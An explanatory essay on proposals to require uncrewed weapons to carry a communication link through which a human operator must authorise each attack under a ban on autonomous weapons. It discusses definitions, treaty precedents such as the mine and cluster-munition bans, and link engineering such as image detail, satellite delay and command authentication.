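# Mandatory communication links for uncrewed weapons under a ban on autonomous weapons

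## What is a mandatory communication link, and what would it separate?

A mandatory communication link is a proposed arms-control rule that would require every uncrewed armed drone, boat or ground vehicle to have a two-way channel to a remote human operator. The machine could attack only a target the operator had selected, and only on the operator's order. The proposal is part of the debate about banning autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. If a ban left remote-controlled weapons lawful, someone would have to be able to distinguish them from autonomous ones.

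Two armed drones of the same model can have the same airframe, camera, warhead and radio but different software. One sends its pictures to an operator a hundred kilometres away and fires only when she marks a target and orders the attack. The other runs the same pictures through its own software, picks a target and fires, with or without anybody watching. An inspector walking round them on the ground would see no difference between them.

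Something close to this pair already exists in a single product. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator who supervises and can step in. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators in the field reportedly also approve or abort each attack. This claim comes from the maker itself, in a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. If it is right, the Altius is kept from choosing its own targets partly by operating procedure, which an army can change quickly.

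### Autonomous and remotely operated weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Official definitions share this core meaning but differ in their details.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive does not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides by hand.

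Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, pointed out that the 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" and the new one uses only "operator". The change seems to matter little, since the new text still defines an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, still uses the older phrase. A larger revision may follow, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June to update the directive.

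The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by what triggers the strike. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, its sensors trigger a strike by matching something in the surroundings to a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose which particular person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or only lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

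For a link rule, how the two definitions treat groups of targets matters more than their obvious difference over mines. The US directive classes weapons as "semi-autonomous" if they engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then search for them one by one. Under the ICRC's definition, the swarm would probably count as autonomous once it sorted vehicles by profile, because no person had chosen the vehicle it struck. The definition a treaty adopted might therefore determine whether one order over a link could cover a whole formation or each tank would need its own order.

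A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon for which a person selects targets and orders attacks from a distance. The weapon can still hold its altitude, follow a route and steer through the last seconds to a target the operator has marked (terminal guidance) by itself.

"Engagement", the military word for an attack, has a broad and a narrow sense. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) used it broadly, for a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target and includes finding, tracking, identifying and ranking targets and timing the shot. In the narrow sense, an engagement is a single use of force against a selected target. This sense suits a link rule better because software already does much of the finding and tracking in weapons that people control.

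Writers on the subject also sort weapons by the person's role in this "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop orders each attack. A person on the loop supervises and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun by itself, and a person out of the loop does neither. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the American semi-autonomous class, which includes fire-and-forget missiles. Being in the loop therefore requires that a person chose the target, but not that the person stays in contact with the weapon until impact.

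### What travels over the link

The communication link connects the weapon to the operator's console. The weapon sends video and other sensor data, its position, and reports on its condition and actions. The US directive already requires part of this. Operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must get clear feedback on the system's status and be able to see which actions they are responsible for and which the machine will perform. The operator uses the console to send steering commands, the choice of target, the order to attack and, if she changes her mind in time, the order to break off the attack.

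The operator needs both directions of the link, because she relies on the pictures she receives to make an informed decision and on the orders she sends to carry it out.

### To authorise, to stop or to report

A treaty could set three different requirements for the link, and they are easy to confuse because the same radio may be used for each.

The most demanding rule would require a person to authorise each attack over the link, which would put that person in the loop. A mechanism called a firing interlock would stop the weapon from firing until a valid command arrived. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) specifies a person "in the loop" and expressly rejects "on the loop" as the general standard.

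A weaker rule would let the weapon select and strike targets by itself, provided a person could stop the attack. Ships' close-in guns, which shoot at incoming missiles, commonly work this way, with an operator who can cancel or suspend firing. The ICRC's treaty proposals include a requirement of this type, calling for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation for autonomous weapons that the treaty would restrict but not ban.

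The weakest rule would require only that the weapon report what it is doing or has done. A report may help a commander or an investigator later, but it gives nobody any say in the attack.

The practical difference shows when contact is lost. Suppose a drone is circling over a column of vehicles and the enemy jams its radio. If a person must authorise each attack over the link, the drone may not fire on a target that nobody has approved. If the link only has to let a person stop an attack, the drone attacks because it receives no order to stop. A drone that only has to report its attacks also goes ahead, and headquarters finds out afterwards or not at all. A designer could make the stop rule stricter by having the weapon stand down whenever it lost contact, but while the link worked, the weapon would still choose targets that no person had picked.

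Only the authorising rule distinguishes the two identical drones. The autonomous one could have a working abort function and send back a full account of its flight, and still have chosen its own target. Both drones have a radio, so having one is not enough; the attack has to depend on the command. Gubrud and Altmann warn that converting a weapon that can already find, track and rank targets to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

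There is a dispute about this dependence in the case of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. A United Nations report in 2021 described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without data connectivity between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The argument is currently about what happened on one occasion. Under an authorising rule, the first question would be whether the drone could select and attack a target without a connection. If it could, its design would break the rule regardless of what happened in Libya.

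### What a ban would forbid and what it would leave

Under the convention that Gubrud and Altmann outline, states would agree not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapons capable of selecting and engaging targets autonomously. They would also commit to having an accountable human select the target and decide to attack each time a robotic weapon uses force. Remotely operated weapons would remain lawful. Some defensive systems that intercept missiles and shells too fast for humans to react to might also remain lawful, under supervision. The treaty could exclude simple devices such as proximity fuses, heat-seeking missiles and mines as merely automatic, though the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons.

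The prohibition depends on what a weapon can do, so the autonomous drone in the pair would be illegal even if its owner never used the autonomous function. An Altius whose operators approve every attack might be illegal too.

The ICRC proposes a narrower ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target human beings, and limit the rest. An autonomous drone that attacked only warships, far from civilians, might remain lawful under those terms. Requiring each strike to be authorised over a communication link would then be stricter than the treaty itself. States have adopted neither plan.

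Any such treaty also needs a standard for what the person at the console must do. The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person has enough information, time and authority to decide on a use of force. How much is enough is disputed, and Just Security calls the phrase ambiguous. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is even looser. The Congressional Research Service explains that it does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

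Gubrud and Altmann require much more. Their commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must hold fire if the system does not supply the information needed to do so. They also complain that the American definition of target selection does not make clear whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target's image or can just say "Go". The link would transmit either order. It can guarantee that a command was necessary, but not that the operator gave it carefully, since a hasty command also opens the interlock.

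### From Sparrow to Gubrud and Altmann

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early case for arms control of robotic weapons while Predator drones were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, argued that such weapons would make it politically easier to go to war, and that armed drones loitering just outside a rival's borders could start a war by accident. He proposed limiting the range of uncrewed weapons and the length of their missions. Failing that, he proposed banning states from stationing armed ones near other countries in peacetime, and at the very least capping the destructive power of the long-range ones. He also wanted states to find a way to resist the drive towards autonomous weapons, which he admitted was a more controversial suggestion.

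Sparrow treats the communication link as a weakness and does not propose making it mandatory. He argues that satellite connections are a predictable target for an enemy, so a weapon that can operate without them has an obvious military advantage. He also recognized the identification problem, writing that two weapons with the same engines, armament and sensors may have very different capacities depending on their programming.

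The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not, if it lost communications, select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This rule was national policy and covered only semi-autonomous weapons. The same directive left a route to approval for fully autonomous ones. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version omits the rule.

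Gubrud, then at Princeton, and Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund, published their paper in May 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers unconnected with the Red Cross. They ask how anyone could verify compliance with a treaty that permits remotely operated weapons. They rely mainly on sealed records of each attack, which inspectors could check afterwards. As part of that scheme, the operator's console sends the weapon an identifying code over its communication link, which shows that the two were in contact at the time.

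The scheme therefore depends on a working link, although the paper does not present one as a separate treaty clause. Its central obligations are that humans select the targets and decide to attack, and the link appears only as the channel between console and weapon. A remotely operated weapon could hardly meet those obligations without a link, so the requirement is a fair inference from the paper. Anyone drafting a treaty would still have to write the requirement down and decide whether the link must carry the authorisation for an attack or only be present when one happens.

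## Why would a ban regulate how weapons are built as well as how they are used?

Most of the law of war concerns what people do with weapons. It forbids attacks on civilians, for example, whether the attacker uses a rifle or a drone. Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out that a new treaty could also cover development and production. A mandatory communication link would be a rule of this second kind, because it governs how states must build a weapon.

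The case for regulating how weapons are built is that remotely operated and autonomous weapons can share the same hardware, and converting one into the other may take only a change of software. A list of banned models would therefore soon be out of date, so the treaty has to name features that every armed uncrewed system must have, in the air, on land and at sea. Different authors supply different steps of this argument, and some steps are much stronger than others.

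### From shared hardware to a required feature

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, treats it as generally true that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons share hardware. This is clearly true of large drones with good cameras and a capable computer, but less true of the cheapest weapons. A hobby drone that carries a grenade and sends back analogue video has nothing on board that could recognise a tank, so its owner would have to add a processor first. Adding one is easy, however, so sorting weapons by their appearance still wouldn't work. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, notes that owners can sometimes simply swap a drone's weapons and software, so an inspection shows only what the drone is on that day.

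Gubrud and Altmann warned that a switch might be enough to make a weapon autonomous, but they also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need long development and testing in autonomous mode, which a state would find hard to hide on a large scale. Sparrow was less confident of this. He argued that engineers with an accurate simulation of a weapon could write and test new software without touching the weapon, then transform its performance with an update. The two views are compatible, since good software that takes years to write can be installed in minutes. But a treaty that allowed remotely operated weapons to pick out likely targets for their operators would let states develop much of that software openly. They would need to hide only the part that attacks those targets without an operator's approval.

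A design requirement is meant to prevent a software change alone from making a remotely piloted weapon autonomous. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a short proposal to build such weapons with no connection between the onboard processors and the firing circuits. If a drone's main computer can send the signal that releases a missile, a new program can send it too. Under the proposal, the firing circuit would be wired only to the equipment that receives the operator's command. A new program could still find a target and aim at it, but it could not fire until somebody opened the drone and rewired it. Converting a fleet of several thousand would then require rewiring each drone as well as uploading new software.

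The arrangement suits a drone that fires a gun or a missile, but is less suited to one that is itself the bomb, because the processor that steers it into a target carries out most of the attack and a simple impact fuse then detonates the warhead. For such a drone, the required feature would have to control whether the warhead can arm.

The World Economic Forum article gives a reason to worry about conversion even if states keep their promises. A small terrorist group can fly only a few remotely piloted weapons, because each one needs a pilot, but it could release a very large number of autonomous ones. Since a rule on use doesn't bind a group that captures or buys a weapon, the ban would also regulate how the weapon is built, which at least makes it harder to convert.

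Treaty lists have gone out of date before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, included a list of the types it covered, which its members stopped updating in 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of named chemicals, called schedules. Novichok nerve agents were not on them when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the members added them the following year. The attack was still illegal, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose. An outdated list does little harm if the treaty also has a general rule. For weapons that differ only in software, that rule would have to be based on what the weapon can do without a person, and requiring a communication link is one way to specify that.

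A ban would require a link on every uncrewed weapon because inspectors cannot tell by looking which ones are autonomous. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, told Breaking Defense (2019) that this is as true of tanks and warships as of aircraft. A rule for aircraft alone would also encourage states to put the same software into boats. But a rule for every uncrewed weapon would cover torpedoes and cruise missiles, so a treaty would need exemptions or a narrower definition.

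### Would a rule on use be enough?

These are arguments against banning particular models, but not yet against a treaty that leaves construction unregulated and only requires states to have a person decide on each attack.

A rule on how weapons are used has advantages. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty centred on a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because the obligation governs conduct rather than a particular system, the drafters don't have to foresee every technology. Alwardt suggests worldwide rules of engagement for uncrewed weapons, which could, for example, keep them out of cities or reserve certain decisions for people. These rules would avoid the problem of telling military drones from civilian ones, but he concedes that nobody has a proven way to verify them.

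Rules on how weapons are used have a discouraging record. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present. Complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and exploding bullets, mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others did badly. The paper's main examples of such rules are those on submarines and aerial bombing.

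The submarine case is quite similar to the drone case. Under a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a place of safety. To do that, it had to surface, which revealed its position and exposed it to ramming or shelling. Navies abandoned the rule in the Second World War, when obeying it meant giving up the advantage of having a submarine. A drone force that had to wait for a human order while the enemy jammed its radios would face the same temptation to break the rule, and if the ban regulated only how weapons are used, only discipline would prevent the force from doing so.

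This comparison has limits, because a mandatory link is not a complete ban either. It permits a weapon on a condition, and Scharre and Lamberth found that such conditions are fragile. But they also found that complicated rules may be more workable in peacetime than in war, which favors a design requirement because it takes effect at the factory, away from combat. However, their evidence for that finding comes largely from treaties that only Washington and Moscow had to agree on, and armed drones have far more owners.

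Rivals' fear of each other is another reason to regulate how weapons are built. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the threat of reprisal holds states to arms control agreements more than legal penalties do. Suppose two neighbours each own ten thousand drones that a software upload could make autonomous, and both have promised never to do it. Each has to plan for the other breaking its promise, and the obvious precaution is to have its own upload ready. If conversion required rewiring every drone, each side might get some warning, though how much is uncertain because a state could do the rewiring indoors.

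Altmann still relies on a rule about use, with compliance checked afterwards from the sealed records that he and Gubrud proposed. But keeping those records requires recorders in both the console and the weapon, so the treaty would also regulate construction, although only to provide evidence and not to block a shot.

Human Rights Watch also includes features built into the weapon, which it calls "technological components", in its account of meaningful human control. These include the ability to pass relevant information to the operator and the ability of a person to intervene after activation, though it adds that no such component is sufficient by itself. These features amount to a link for informing the operator and stopping the weapon, but not for authorising attacks. Gubrud and Altmann go further in one respect and suggest standards for the operator's controls: an unmistakable action to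 start each attack, another to select the target if there is any ambiguity, and perhaps an exchange of confirmations between operator and weapon.

The serious proposals on both sides combine rules on design with rules on use, and it is hard to see how they could avoid doing so. A design requirement cannot replace a rule on use, because an operator can order a massacre over a working link.

### Banning all armed uncrewed vehicles

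A much simpler treaty would forbid arming uncrewed vehicles at all. Altmann thinks this would be best for both international security and verification. Bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (reinforced attachment points under the wings and fuselage) are visible from the outside, so inspectors could confirm that a vehicle had none of them without examining its software. Observers at military exercises could also watch for weapons training. Gubrud and Altmann add that most uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors would not confuse them with piloted ones.

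Altmann nevertheless thinks the idea is politically unachievable. By his count, around 40 countries have armed drones and around 30 develop or produce them, and these countries will not give them up soon. In 2024, he thought weapons that search an area for their own targets were not yet an established class, apart from possible early use in Libya and Ukraine, so banning them would not take away anything armies relied on. He also warned that this opportunity might be gone within a few years.

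The total ban may also have become harder to verify. Alwardt observes that a high payload no longer reliably identifies a military drone, because civilian drones now carry freight and scientific instruments. A crop-spraying drone can drop a grenade even though it has no weapon mounts. Visible signs work for vehicles the size of a Predator, but a soldier can arm a small drone with a bracket and some tape, so a ban on arming small drones again becomes a rule about how they are used.

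### Limits on size, range, payload or endurance

Sparrow's proposed caps on range and mission length belong to an older kind of arms control that limits measurable quantities. They make sense for his purpose, which is to keep armed machines away from borders whether a person or a machine picks the targets.

Limits on features such as range and payload cannot separate autonomous weapons from remotely operated ones, because two drones with identical hardware have the same range and payload whether software or a person controls them. A cap might even allow the wrong machines, since small, cheap drones that attack in large numbers would pass under most limits, while a large drone with a full crew of operators on the ground would not. Such thresholds also leave gaps. The CFE treaty, for example, defined a battle tank as a tracked vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres,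 so a ten-tonne armed robot would not have counted as a tank.

Range and endurance can also be increased. A lighter warhead leaves room for more fuel, and Sparrow himself mentions American research on refuelling drones in flight. Governments can reinterpret numerical limits as well. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states, restricts sales of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some of these drones more leniently if they flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour. Alwardt blames commercial interests for the regime's general erosion.

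A variation is to narrow the ban by risk. Zachary Kallenborn, in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, suggests limiting a treaty to weapons that use machine learning against people. He also suggests an alternative that would sort autonomous weapons into tiers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals, with a ship's missile defences in the lowest tier and autonomous nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the highest. One of his models is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which covers anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines that need heavy pressure to go off. A narrower treaty might win over some military powers, but it would have the same verification problem as a full ban. An inspector can test a mine's pressure plate by pressing it, but whether a drone looks for people or for trucks depends on its software.

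### What earlier treaties required

Treaties have regulated how weapons are built for more than a century. The earliest useful example is the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines. It banned drifting mines unless they were built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Moored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed their target. The rule on drifting mines is close to the modern idea that a weapon must stop being dangerous once human control ends.

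An expert who opened a mine could check for such a mechanism, for instance a switch that the pull of the mooring cable keeps closed. But the convention provided for no inspections, and states whose mines fell short promised only to convert them as soon as possible. The convention also applied only if every belligerent had joined, and Russia had not when the First World War began. Loose mines sank neutral ships and fishing boats in both world wars. By 1939 Germany was laying magnetic mines, which the convention, written for contact mines, did not mention. As recently as September 2022, a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea. Navies have probably followed the torpedo rule more closely, since a live torpedo adrift also endangers the navy that fired it.

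Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, is far more exact. It requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

Anyone with enough mines could test this. To be 95 per cent confident of the one-in-a-thousand figure, a tester would have to lay about 3,000 mines and find that none still worked after 120 days. Testing the 10 per cent figure with the same confidence would take 29 mines without a failure. The protocol leaves such testing to the states themselves, and experience with earlier American mines of this type gave reason to doubt the results. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002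 that a clearance contractor had found well over a thousand of them unexploded in one sector of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War, where the Pentagon's test results implied a handful. Compliance with a link treaty would be harder to test, because a rule that weapons cannot fire without a command permits no failures, and no number of tests can establish that a weapon will never fail.

Many governments thought the protocol too weak and negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. The treaty dropped the distinction between mines that become inactive over time and mines that stay active, and based its ban on human control instead. It bans mines that the victim sets off but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, which is why Human Rights Watch cites it as a precedent.

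The Mine Ban Treaty is probably the closest parallel to the two identical drones, because it covers some mines that either a soldier or a victim can set off. A soldier can fire the American Claymore by hand, which the treaty allows, or rig it to a tripwire, which the treaty forbids. The text doesn't require members to alter their Claymores, but several have reported modifying the mines or destroying the tripwire parts so that only a soldier can fire them. Those states evidently thought a promise about use was not quite enough. Their task was easier than a drone maker's would be, since a tripwire fuse is a metal object that an official can count and throw away.

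The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions puts its design rules into its definition of the weapons it bans. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, many of which are left unexploded and kill people later. A weapon falls outside the definition if it meets five criteria. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

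The drafters had learned not to trust reliability figures. The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, left about 1 per cent duds in tests, but a 2007 report by Norwegian People's Aid and others put the rate in the 2006 strikes on Lebanon at around 10 per cent. The Convention on Cluster Munitions therefore uses criteria that people can check by counting, weighing or taking the munition apart, and sets no maximum failure rate. The American CBU-105 bomb, whose makers advertised very few duds, still does not meet these criteria because it carries 40 warheads and each is too light.

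Scharre and Lamberth rank the mine and cluster-munition bans as largely successful, although neither has a formal inspection regime. The bans have succeeded mostly among their members. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the cluster convention, have both used cluster munitions since 2022.

One of the five criteria for exemption from the cluster-munition ban should worry anyone drafting a ban on autonomous weapons, because it requires each submunition to detect and engage its own target. Such a submunition is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, whose two submunitions search the ground for vehicles as they fall, meets the criteria. In 2008 the sensor counted in the weapon's favour because it made a wasted or misdirected explosion less likely. By 2023 campaigners were asking states to ban weapons for having such a sensor.

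### The case against design requirements

That reversal illustrates the first complaint about design requirements, which is that they become outdated. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that states can predict how a new technology will develop, and conclude that early bans work better when they focus on the intent behind a weapon. They cite the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently. A link clause drafted in 2013 might well have required a radio, and would not have accounted for the drones that Russia and Ukraine now steer through fibre-optic cable.

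Intent is a poor guide for uncrewed weapons, however, because the owner of a convertible drone can declare any intent it likes. A better reply is to base the rule on function and require that the weapon be unable to attack until a person has selected the target and sent the order. The technical details can go into an annex that the members revise. They may neglect the annex, as the CFE treaty's members neglected its list, but the main obligation would still apply.

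States can also follow the wording of a design requirement while defeating its purpose. In 1899 they banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany began its gas attacks in 1915 by releasing the gas from canisters, a loophole that Scharre and Lamberth attribute to the drafters' failure to mention canisters. A state could similarly evade a mandatory link requirement by building an interlock with a hidden bypass. Alwardt considers a related design, in which the weapon's programming forbids it to kill unless an operator deliberately takes full control, but he admits that nobody has a trusted way to make such programming permanent or to verify it. Separate wiring would be harder to undo than a line of code, but a state could still undo it. The case for separate wiring depends on the delay this would involve and the chance of getting caught.

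The complaint about legitimacy is the hardest to answer. A rule that describes the acceptable version of a weapon can lend that version legitimacy. When the United States decided in November 2024 to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, officials defended the decision by pointing out that the mines were "non-persistent" and became inert when their batteries ran out. Ukraine was then a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines even if they deactivate themselves. Officials could defend a drone with a certified link in the same way, however its operators used it.

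The usual reply is that armed drones are already widely accepted. States that own them aren't waiting for a treaty's approval, and I doubt a certificate would change many purchasing decisions.

Drafting can reduce the problem further. Scharre and Lamberth note that the mine and cluster-munition treaties open with a flat prohibition, "never under any circumstances", and keep the complicated exceptions in the definitions. The first article of a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise forbid weapons that can select and attack targets without a person, and its definitions could set out how a weapon must be built to fall outside that class. The stigma would then attach to autonomy, and requiring a link to avoid it would not imply approval of linked weapons. This would still offer nothing to people who object to drone warfare as such.

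## What would the link have to do, and what should happen when it fails?

If a treaty required a person's order before each attack, an engineer building a weapon to comply would also need to know how clear the operator's picture must be, how old that picture may be when the order arrives, how the weapon checks that the order is genuine, and what the weapon does when no order can reach it.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three things a supervisor needs to step in: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls. A person who must authorise each attack needs the same three things before the weapon fires. Gubrud and Altmann give no figures for picture quality or delay, so plausible figures have to come from ordinary engineering.

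Suppose a drone is circling five kilometres from a road, its operator is on another continent, and a truck comes into view.

### A picture good enough to judge the target

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, showed people scale models through an image intensifier and measured how much detail they needed. In a digital picture, his results mean that an observer needs about 2 pixels across the target's narrower side to notice something is there, 8 to tell what kind of thing it is, and 13 to identify it more exactly, for example as a particular type of vehicle. At each of these thresholds, the observer succeeds only about half the time.

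If the drone's camera is 1,280 pixels wide and zooms in until its view is one degree across, the picture covers about 87 metres of road and each pixel covers about 7 centimetres. A truck 2.3 metres high is then about 34 pixels tall, which is plenty. A person half a metre wide is only about 7 pixels across, so the operator might struggle to tell that it is a person. She could not tell a rifle from a shovel, because a rifle barrel is narrower than one pixel. A treaty would therefore do better to specify how much detail of the target the operator must have when she gives the order than to set a minimum standard for the camera, which would achieve little.

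The video also has to fit through the link. A 1,280 by 720 camera recording 30 frames a second at 24 bits a pixel produces about 660 megabits every second. Ordinary video compression reduces this to roughly 3 to 5 megabits, which a satellite terminal or a good radio can carry. It does this mostly by discarding fine detail and sending only the parts of the picture that change, so on a weak link small moving objects blur first, and those may be what the operator most needs to see.

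Gubrud and Altmann do not want the commander to rely even on "preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, this would forbid compression and require a link more than a hundred times as fast as one that carries compressed video. They presumably meant software that interprets the scene, but the boundary between compression and interpretation is not obvious. A weapon could save bandwidth by sending only a small still picture of each vehicle it found, without its surroundings, so an operator looking at a clear picture of a truck would not see the school behind it.

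Commands need far less capacity than pictures. MAVLink, an open protocol that many small drones use for commands and status reports, limits each message to 280 bytes, which even a very poor link of 10 kilobits a second can carry in under a quarter of a second. A failing link can therefore still deliver orders after it has stopped delivering useful pictures. A rule that required only a valid order would then let the operator fire without seeing the target. A stricter rule could have the weapon refuse an attack order unless it had recently sent the operator video above some minimum quality.

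### How far the target moves

Geostationary satellites orbit about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel that far, so the drone's picture takes about 0.24 seconds to go up to the satellite and down to the ground station, and the operator's order takes another 0.24 seconds to go back. When the order arrives, the picture that prompted it is at least 0.48 seconds old, not counting the time the operator took to decide. Near the edge of the satellite's coverage, the path is longer and the minimum is closer to 0.56 seconds.

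Real systems are slower, because the camera, compression, encryption, screen and route on the ground all add delay. Journalists reported in 2015 that the United States relayed its Middle Eastern drone traffic through Ramstein, in Germany, and then by fibre-optic cable to America. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 9,000-kilometre cable adds about 0.045 seconds each way. Published accounts of the American Predator and Reaper usually put the total delay at one to two seconds. This is too slow for a safe landing, so the Air Force long used crews near the runway, with a direct radio connection, for take-off and landing.

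Short links are much faster. The Chinese company DJI has advertised a 28-millisecond delay for its racing drones' video goggles. Low-orbit satellites fall in between, but much closer to the fast end. SpaceX reported in 2024 that signals from its American Starlink customers typically made the round trip in 33 milliseconds at busy times.

The distance a target covers during the delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 16.7 metres every second, so in 0.48 seconds it moves 8 metres, more than its own length. The last column of the table adds 3.5 seconds of human thought, still a quick decision, to a total delay of 1.5 seconds.

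| Target | 0.05 s (local radio) | 0.48 s (geostationary minimum) | 1.5 s (realistic satellite delay) | 5 s (with time to decide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking, 5 km/h | 0.07 m | 0.7 m | 2 m | 7 m |
| Truck, 60 km/h | 0.8 m | 8 m | 25 m | 83 m |
| Speedboat, 40 knots | 1 m | 10 m | 31 m | 103 m |
| Incoming missile, 250 m/s | 13 m | 120 m | 375 m | 1,250 m |

The delay does more harm to the operator's decision than to the missile's accuracy. A missile that averages 300 metres a second takes about 17 seconds to fly the five kilometres to the road, and the truck drives nearly 280 metres in that time, so the missile has to follow it anyway. But in five seconds the truck can move from an empty stretch of road into a market, and the operator's order would then be based on an outdated view of the scene. For a ship defending itself against a missile, five seconds may be a large part of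 the time available, so several proposals would exempt such defences.

Delay can also make the weapon attack the wrong thing. Suppose the operator puts her cursor on the truck in a picture that is already out of date. If the drone applied the cursor's position to its current view, it might mark the bus behind the truck. The order therefore has to identify the picture she was looking at, so that the drone can retrieve it from memory, identify the object under the cursor, and track that object forward to the present. If the truck has passed under a bridge and two trucks have come out, the software cannot reliably determine which one she meant, so the drone should send a new picture and wait.

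An order to attack should also expire when the picture it was based on gets too old. The limit might be two seconds for a moving vehicle in a town, but could be much longer for an aircraft parked on a runway. A single limit for every target would either forbid using a slow link to attack the parked aircraft or allow careless attacks in the town.

### A genuine order, a confirmation and a way to stop

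The weapon must reject orders from anyone but its operators, and genuine orders that an enemy has recorded and sent again. MAVLink's optional signing feature shows how a cheap drone can do both. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message, including the time and a short code computed from the message, the time and a secret key. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If anyone has altered even one bit, the codes do not match, and the chance of guessing a correct code is about one in 280 trillion.

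The time stamp protects against replayed recordings, because the drone discards any message older than the last one it accepted on the same connection. But when a new connection starts, MAVLink accepts a time stamp up to a minute old. That delay is harmless for an order to go home but far too long for an order to attack, since the truck drives a kilometre in a minute. A weapon could instead attach a new random number to each picture and accept an attack order only if it contained that number. The number would prove that the order was recent and tie it to the picture the operator saw.

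Gubrud and Altmann would also tie the order to particular people. The operator and the commander would each keep a physical key with an encrypted identity code, and the weapon would not work without the keys. A stolen key would still work, but an army would know whose it was.

In the exchange of confirmations that Gubrud and Altmann suggest, the drone sends a picture, the operator sends back her choice of target, the drone sends a new picture with a box around the truck, and the operator sends the order to attack. Through a geostationary satellite, the signals spend 0.96 seconds travelling, twice the minimum for a single exchange. The extra step does not make her final decision any more out of date, because she bases it on the new picture, and it gives her a chance to notice if the box is around the bus instead. For most attacks on the ground, this looks well worth the extra half second.

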